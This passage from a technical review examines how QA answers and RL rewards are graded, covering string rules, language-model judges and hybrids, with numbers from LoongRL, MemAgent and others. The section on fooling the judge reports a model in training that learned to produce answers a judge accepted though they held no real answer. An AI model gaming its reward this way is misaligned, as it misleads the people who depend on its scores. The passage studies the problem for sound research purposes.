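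A second comparison in the same paper understates the baselines' averages through an arithmetic error. It covers five datasets from LongBench, a collection of tests on long documents. MemAgent's printed average is the sum of its five scores divided by five, but each RAG baseline's sum is divided by six. The best 14-billion-parameter baseline is therefore listed at 39.4%, although its scores average 47.3%. Correcting the error reduces MemAgent's lead over that baseline from 11.6 points to 3.7, and its lead among the 7-billion-parameter systems from 17.6 points to 11.5.

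### One benchmark, two scales

LoongRL and MemAgent report results on the same five LongBench datasets. The table below compares a baseline from one paper with a trained system from the other, as a reader might. The first column gives Wang and colleagues' scores for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the second gives Yu and colleagues' scores for the trained 7-billion-parameter MemAgent.

| Dataset | Untrained Qwen, in the LoongRL paper (%) | Trained MemAgent, in its own paper (%) |
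|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 50.5 | 74.0 |
| MuSiQue | 34.0 | 47.0 |
| NarrativeQA | 44.5 | 21.5 |
| QASPER | 46.0 | 29.0 |
| Average | 48.9 | 48.2 |

On average, the untrained model scores slightly higher than the trained one. The trained model does much better on two of the three multi-hop datasets, where most answers are names. Its lower scores on NarrativeQA and QASPER, which ask about stories and research papers, cancel that advantage.

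The grading rules are the most likely reason. Reference answers to questions about a plot or a research method are often phrases, and MemAgent's test rule requires the model's answer to contain the whole phrase. Wang and colleagues say their evaluation follows QwenLong-L1, whose model judge can accept a paraphrase that substring match rejects.

The other scores in the two papers show the same pattern. In MemAgent's LongBench comparison, no system scores above 29% on QASPER, including the 14-billion-parameter ones. In LoongRL's main comparison, every model scores at least 42% on QASPER, and one that scores only 11.1% on MuSiQue still gets 42.5%. Differences in prompts, output limits or the handling of long documents could also contribute to the gap. Nobody has regraded one paper's saved answers with the other's rule, so the size of each effect is unknown.

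The gain within each paper is easier to interpret because the researchers scored the trained and untrained models on the same scale. LoongRL's 7-billion-parameter model rose from 48.9% to 72.4% after training, though the two versions generated their answers slightly differently. The trained model's score is an average over eight randomly sampled answers per question, while the untrained model ran at temperature 0, which makes it choose the most likely word at every step.

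### When smooth progress looks sudden

An older debate about strict metrics concerned gains from larger models rather than from further training. Some abilities had seemed to appear abruptly once language models reached a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing metrics could make improvement look abrupt even if the models were improving steadily as they grew.

If a model gets each token of an *L*-token answer right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of an exact match is *p*^*L*.

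| Chance of getting each token right | 1-token answer | 5-token answer | 10-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A metric that gives credit for each correct token would show gradual improvement throughout. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the model had no ability until *p* reached about 70%, and then acquired it quickly.

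One reply is that the strict metric often measures what people need. A ten-digit sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so a jump in accuracy from 3% to 35% matters to a user even if an underlying quantity improved more smoothly. Another is that showing a metric can create a jump doesn't prove that every observed jump arose that way.

The formula fits long calculations better than short factual answers. Names have few tokens, and those tokens aren't independent. A model that has written "Mary Wollstonecraft", for example, is very likely to get "Shelley" right. But a search agent's exact-match score is a similar product of rates, because the agent has to finish, find the answer and word it correctly. If each of the three rates rises from 50% to 90%, exact match rises from 12.5% to 72.9%. An abrupt rise during training may therefore reflect steady progress on all three, or rapid progress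 on one.

### What a paper needs to report

To separate these effects, a reader needs the following for both the untrained and the trained model:

- The full grading procedure for the reward and for every test score, including how the program extracts the answer and normalises it. MemAgent's training reward is clear only from the notes to its code.
- The share of questions that received a readable answer.
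- Exact match and substring match on the same saved answers, with the average answer length.
- Human grades for a random sample of those answers, including some that each rule accepted and some that it rejected.

The training curve can't replace these scores, because the rewards have different scales. At the first checkpoint in Leiden, between 4.5% and 4.8% of rollouts were exact matches under each of the three rewards, but the average reward was 0.045 with exact match, 0.072 with token F1 and 0.113 with the floor. In the seed 44 runs, the model trained with the floor later reached the highest peak reward of the three, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, 20.5%.

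The paper should also say how much effort went into the baseline. If the researchers tried 12 prompts for their own system, they should try as many for the untrained model, and let a RAG baseline use as many passages as improve its results. A prompt with several examples of short answers is an easy additional control, since it shows the model the expected form without any training. If the trained model's lead nearly disappears against that baseline, most of the lead probably came from how its answers were worded.

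A control that takes more compute is to train a second model on the same questions with the same reward, but without the feature under test, so that both models can learn the expected answer format. Jin and colleagues did this by removing the search engine.

Researchers can also measure the effect of wording using replies they have already collected. They could give the untrained model's replies to a second model, without the reference answers, and ask it to cut each reply down to the answer it gives. Grading the shortened replies by exact match would show how many points the baseline had lost to extra words. Exact match would still reject correct answers that use a different name from the reference, and someone would need to check that the second model hadn't corrected any mistakes.

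## Does a language-model judge solve the problem?

A model judge corrects most of the errors that string rules make because of wording, and in several studies, using one as the reward produced better models. But a judge can't correct a faulty reference answer, and it makes mistakes of its own. A model in training can also learn to produce outputs that a weak judge wrongly accepts.

### How a judge grades an answer

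The grading program sends a language model a prompt containing instructions, the question, the reference and the answer being graded. The language model usually returns "correct" or "incorrect". Some prompts add a third option for replies that don't attempt an answer, and others use a score.

Wan and colleagues tell their judge to accept paraphrases, small typos, different date formats and equal quantities in different units, and to reject hedged or incomplete answers. A judge that follows these instructions accepts "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" and "The novel was written by Mary Shelley", and rejects "Percy Shelley" and "Mary Shelley or Percy Shelley". It also avoids two errors they found in token F1. Token F1 gave 0.67 to a birth date with the wrong year, and it gave 0 to "Eddie Redmayne" because the dataset spelled the name "eddieredmayne".

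Judges now grade many benchmarks. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, comes with a grading template for a judge. When a question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, the template counts "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as wrong. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) uses a judge for FRAMES, DocFinQA, AA-LCR and the question-answering part of LongBench, but still uses fixed rules for LongBench v2, LongReason and GraphWalks. Wan and colleagues use a judge for all ten of their test sets, including GAIA, BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's o3 to grade PrincipiaBench, whose answers are equations, matrices and other expressions.

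### Judges compared with human graders

In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests models on little-known facts, GPT-5.6-Sol's grades matched those of human annotators on 90% to 93% of the responses from four leading models. It ranked the models in the same order as the annotators but scored all four higher, by 1.4 points on average.

A judge can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with those of human graders. The judge agreed with the humans on 88.3% of the answers, but it rejected 15% of the correct ones and accepted only 3% of the wrong ones. It therefore put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, compared with 72.0% under human grading. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the facts but less specific than the judge required.

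In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared language-model judges with string-matching rules on answers from EVOUNA. Their annotators looked up the facts themselves and never saw the reference answers. The table covers 384 answers. For a grader that only accepts or rejects, the columns show the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of correct answers rejected.

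| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Token F1 | 6.9% | 66.6% |
| Substring match | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| Judge, yes or no | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| Judge, five-point scale | 7.1% | 16.1% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

(FactForm is the researchers' own grader, which also looks up facts.)

The yes-or-no judge makes fewer errors of both kinds than substring match, but it still rejects about a fifth of correct answers. Feng and colleagues chose their sample partly based on EVOUNA's original labels, so error rates in an ordinary test may differ.

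### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

Many of the judges' errors come from the references. Among 624 answers that Feng and colleagues used to develop their grader, a yes-or-no judge wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference list was incomplete. On 26 answers that EVOUNA had marked wrong but the annotators found to be true, judges that received only the references gave average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while those that also received retrieved facts gave averages of 0.65 to 0.78.

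The question about where *The Beach* was filmed shows why. Wan and colleagues instruct the judge not to work out the answer itself, so a judge that follows the instruction should reject "Phuket" when the only reference is "island Koh Phi Phi". Without that instruction, the judge could use its own knowledge, but it could then also accept a false answer if that knowledge is wrong.

To address this, Wan and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro to screen out faulty questions, which removed 62% of their original training questions and 39% of a harder set they had added. They then had the agent attempt each remaining question 256 times and kept the ones it sometimes got right, which left 5,512 questions. Training on these improved the agent's average score, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better reference answers from that of better-chosen question difficulty.

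They also cleaned seven of their ten test sets in the same way, so most of the references given to their judges had already passed another model's check. The judges would probably do worse on the original datasets.

### A judge as the reward for a search agent

Wan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with token F1 as the reward, then trained it again with verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The learning curves, each an average of three runs, show that the judge-trained agent did much better, but the paper doesn't give a separate figure for this gain. The average score rose from 61.4% to 71.1% after all the changes, which also included a different training algorithm, new training questions, and letting the agent recover from errors during the test. Error recovery accounts for 1.2 points of the increase, and the judge, algorithm and questions together account for the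 other 8.5.

A more expensive model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, graded the test. The researchers compared it with the cheap judge on 1,176 answers. The two agreed on 97.62% of them, and the researchers examined the 28 disagreements by hand.

| Judge at fault | Too strict | Too lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite, used for training | 11 | 4 |
| Flash, used for testing | 13 | 0 |

The cheap judge was about as accurate as the expensive one on these cases. Training with an even cheaper judge, GPT-5-Nano, produced an equally good agent. But both Gemini models could make the same mistake, which comparing them wouldn't reveal. The researchers also checked 100 of the test judge's verdicts by hand and found "strong agreement", without giving a number. Even if all 100 were correct, the judge's error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

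Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *MMSearch-R1*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, with the option of searching the web. The accuracy reward came from either exact match or GPT-4o, and GPT-4o also graded the tests. The search rate in the table is the number of searches as a share of the maximum allowed.

| Test set | Accuracy, exact-match reward (%) | Accuracy, GPT-4o reward (%) | Search rate, exact-match reward (%) | Search rate, GPT-4o reward (%) |
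|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVQA-test | 59.1 | 62.1 | 83.4 | 88.9 |
| InfoSeek | 57.1 | 59.1 | 68.3 | 81.8 |
| MMSearch | 55.6 | 61.9 | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| SimpleVQA | 58.1 | 59.8 | 56.8 | 72.6 |
| LiveVQA | 48.5 | 54.7 | 86.2 | 76.9 |
| Average | 55.7 | 59.5 | 77.3 | 82.6 |

The GPT-4o reward raised average accuracy by 3.8 points, but more searching doesn't seem to explain the gain. Accuracy rose least on InfoSeek and SimpleVQA, where the search rate rose most, and it rose by 6.2 points on LiveVQA even though the model searched less.

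### Could the test judge explain the gain?

Wu and colleagues used the same GPT-4o prompt to compute the training reward and to grade the test. A model trained this way learns to give answers that GPT-4o accepts, including any wrong answers it tends to accept, and the test also counts those wrong answers as correct.

For this effect to explain the whole 3.8-point gap, GPT-4o would have to accept roughly 9% of the other model's wrong answers. This estimate assumes that both models were equally accurate and that GPT-4o graded the exact-match model without error, which would mean about 44% of each model's answers were wrong. The yes-or-no judges in the two audits above accepted about 3% of wrong answers, but nobody had trained a model against those judges.

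The gap could also arise if GPT-4o rejected fewer correct answers from the model trained with its grades than from the other model. If two-thirds of each model's answers were correct, a rejection rate about six percentage points lower would be enough. This is plausible, because judges commonly reject 15% to 20% of correct answers. The judge-trained model might, for example, have learned to give the amount of detail that GPT-4o tends to accept.

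The test judge could therefore explain none, some or all of the gain. Wu and colleagues could narrow this down by grading both models' saved answers with exact match and with an unrelated judge. This bias is less of a worry in Wan and colleagues' study, because a stronger model graded the test and all 13 of its known errors were too strict. But some risk remains because both judges were Gemini 2.5 models.

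Tests that leave little room for interpretation provide better evidence. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two sets of problems, each with three graders. DeepScaleR consists of competition maths problems with mostly numerical answers. The answers in the Principia Collection are complex expressions that can be written in many equivalent ways. The last row gives scores on AIME 2024, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers.

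| Training set and test | No training | Rule | Small judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, average of eight tests | 13.3 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 |
| Principia, average of eight tests | 13.3 | 16.3 | 9.5 | 31.8 |
| Principia, AIME 2024 only | 12.5 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 22.7 |

The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, beats the rule by less than two points with simple answers and by 15.5 points with complex ones. The result on AIME shows that lenient grading can't fully explain the larger gap. Part of the advantage may come from the data, though, since GPT-OSS-120B also generated the reference answers.

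Factual questions fall between these two cases. Their answers are short but can take several forms, so a judge should help most where the reference lists include few of those forms or where models write full sentences. But in LoongRL, the model trained with a judge scored lower than the models trained with exact match or two-way substring match.

### Different judges, different prompts

Language-model judges don't always agree. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, had GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 grade 200 samples. Their agreement on factual correctness in question answering was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement, which the researchers considered acceptable. On summaries it was only 0.55.

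Newer judges appear steadier on short answers. When Feng and colleagues ran their yes-or-no judge twice on the same answers, it changed its verdict on about 2% of them. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6.1 Terra acted as judges under two other prompts, their scores differed by about 0.02 on average. But Terra declined to grade 8% to 13% of the answers, and a benchmark needs a rule for counting those. In earlier tests with DeepSeek, 79% to 89% of the answers that judges declined to grade were correct, so counting them as wrong would understate the tested model's accuracy.

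Even rare inconsistency in a judge's verdicts can distort GRPO training. Suppose all eight rollouts for a question end in the same wrong answer and the judge accepts it once. That rollout gets an advantage of about 2.6, so training reinforces the reasoning that led to it, although it was no better than the rest. A string rule gives all eight the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. Grading each distinct answer once and reusing the verdict would prevent the problem.

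A judge's instructions can matter more than the choice of judge model. *Memory-R2* (2026), which trains agents with long-term memory, tells its judge to "be generous" and accept an answer that touches on the same topic or date as the reference. A judge that took this literally would accept the wrong city as an answer to where a user lives. Wan and colleagues' prompt requires an answer to mean the same as the reference and rejects hedged answers. Nobody has run both prompts on the same answers, so the size of the difference is unknown, but scores from the two papers are not comparable.

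Judges also differ on incomplete answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found that o3 gave credit for partly correct sets of solutions, which a judge following Wan and colleagues' prompt would reject.

### When a model learns to fool the judge

Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers measures its accuracy on ordinary outputs. But during training, the model's outputs keep shifting toward whatever earns more reward, which can include answers that the judge misgrades.

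*From Accuracy to Robustness* describes a model that learned to exploit its judge in mathematics. The researchers first fine-tuned the judge, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Among answers that a rule had rejected, it then recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. They then used the judge as part of the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B. After about 450 steps the reward jumped, but GPT-4o's grades for the same outputs fell. The model had learned to produce outputs that the judge accepted even though they contained no real answer.

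The best version of that model averaged 55.6% on six maths tests, against 55.0% with the rule alone. On a second set of maths problems, using the fine-tuned judge lowered the final score from 58.7% to 55.5%. In a science experiment, the score fell from 41.4% to 35.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%. The same judge without fine-tuning was less accurate, but training with it produced a better model, which scored 57.3% on the six maths tests.

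A judge's accuracy on a fixed set doesn't reliably predict how well it works as a reward. Aggarwal and colleagues' small judge agreed with people on 82.7% of a set of hard cases, yet the model trained with it on complex answers did worse than the untrained one. They didn't show that the model had exploited the judge, and ordinary grading errors may be enough to explain the result.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, larger judges were generally harder to fool, but size alone didn't prevent them from being fooled. Judges that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning were harder to fool. In a training run with one of these, the judge's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. The model being trained also didn't learn to fool the judge without fine-tuning, even though the researchers could easily do so themselves. They suspect the model was too weak to find the judge's flaws,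 in which case a stronger one might succeed.

These experiments used maths and science questions, and the search-agent studies don't report a comparable failure, but the risk still applies to short factual answers. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses SimpleQA's template as a reward, warns that weaker judges may accept long answers that are wrong. Having people or a stronger judge regularly check a sample of training outputs would show whether the reward still matched correctness.

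### A string rule first, then a judge

Many projects, such as *QwenLong-L1*, combine a string-matching rule with a judge. *SearchArt* and Xu et al. use the judge only on answers the rule hasn't accepted.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the judge without fine-tuning worked this way. Adding it to the rule raised average accuracy by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%. In science, where the rule recognised only 47% of correct answers, adding a different judge raised the final score by 3.6 points.

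The rule also compensates for a weak judge. On DeepScaleR problems, the rule alone accepted 93.5% of correct answers and the small judge alone accepted 77.4%, because small judges sometimes overcomplicate easy cases. Together they accepted 96.8% of correct answers, and 98.6% of the answers they accepted were correct. The answers that reached the judge were harder to grade. It accepted half of the correct ones, and 30% of the answers it accepted were wrong, so the training gain didn't require an accurate judge.

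Which errors a hybrid removes depends on the string rule it starts with.

| Problem | Exact match, then judge | Substring match, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in other words | The judge usually accepts it | The judge usually accepts it |
| Hedge that contains the reference | The judge can reject it | The rule accepts it before the judge can reject it |
| Correct answer missing from the reference list | The judge usually rejects it | The judge usually rejects it |
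| Wrong answer that matches a wrong reference | The rule accepts it | The rule accepts it |
| Output that fools the judge | The judge accepts it | The judge accepts it |

When *Beyond Reward Engineering* tests models on FRAMES and LongBench, it takes the higher of substring match and the judge's score, so it can count hedges and passing mentions as correct even when the judge would have rejected them. Using exact match instead of substring match avoids most of these errors. But neither combination protects against a model that learns to fool the judge, because the judge still scores every answer that the rule rejects. *From Accuracy to Robustness* also combined its fine-tuned judge with a rule.

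Calling the judge only on answers that fail exact match saves money, but not much early in training. In the Leiden experiment, fewer than 5% of early rollouts were exact matches, so a judge would have had to grade over 95% of them.

The cost is modest if a cheap judge is good enough. Feng and colleagues paid about $0.0008 per answer for a judge given only the references. At that price, grading 320 steps with 512 rollouts each, roughly the size of Wan and colleagues' runs, would cost about $130. Xu and colleagues considered much larger judges and found them too expensive and slow for training. Jin and colleagues avoided a learned reward model for Search-R1 partly because retraining one adds cost and complexity, but that objection doesn't apply to a ready-made judge.

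FactForm extends the hybrid idea to incomplete reference lists. A judge first compares the answer with the list and normally gives full credit for a match. If there is no match, it checks the answer against a short note drawn from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia search uses only the question, so a wrong answer can't influence the evidence. This method withheld 8.2% of the credit that correct answers deserved, compared with 19.8% for the yes-or-no judge, but cost about four times as much.

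It also raised the credit given to wrong answers from 2.7% to 7.3%, partly because a loosely worded note can appear to support a false answer. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a benchmark with poor references, but it could be harmful in a training reward. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, accepting wrong answers did more lasting harm than rejecting correct ones. Feng and colleagues tested FactForm only as a grader, so its effect on training is unknown.
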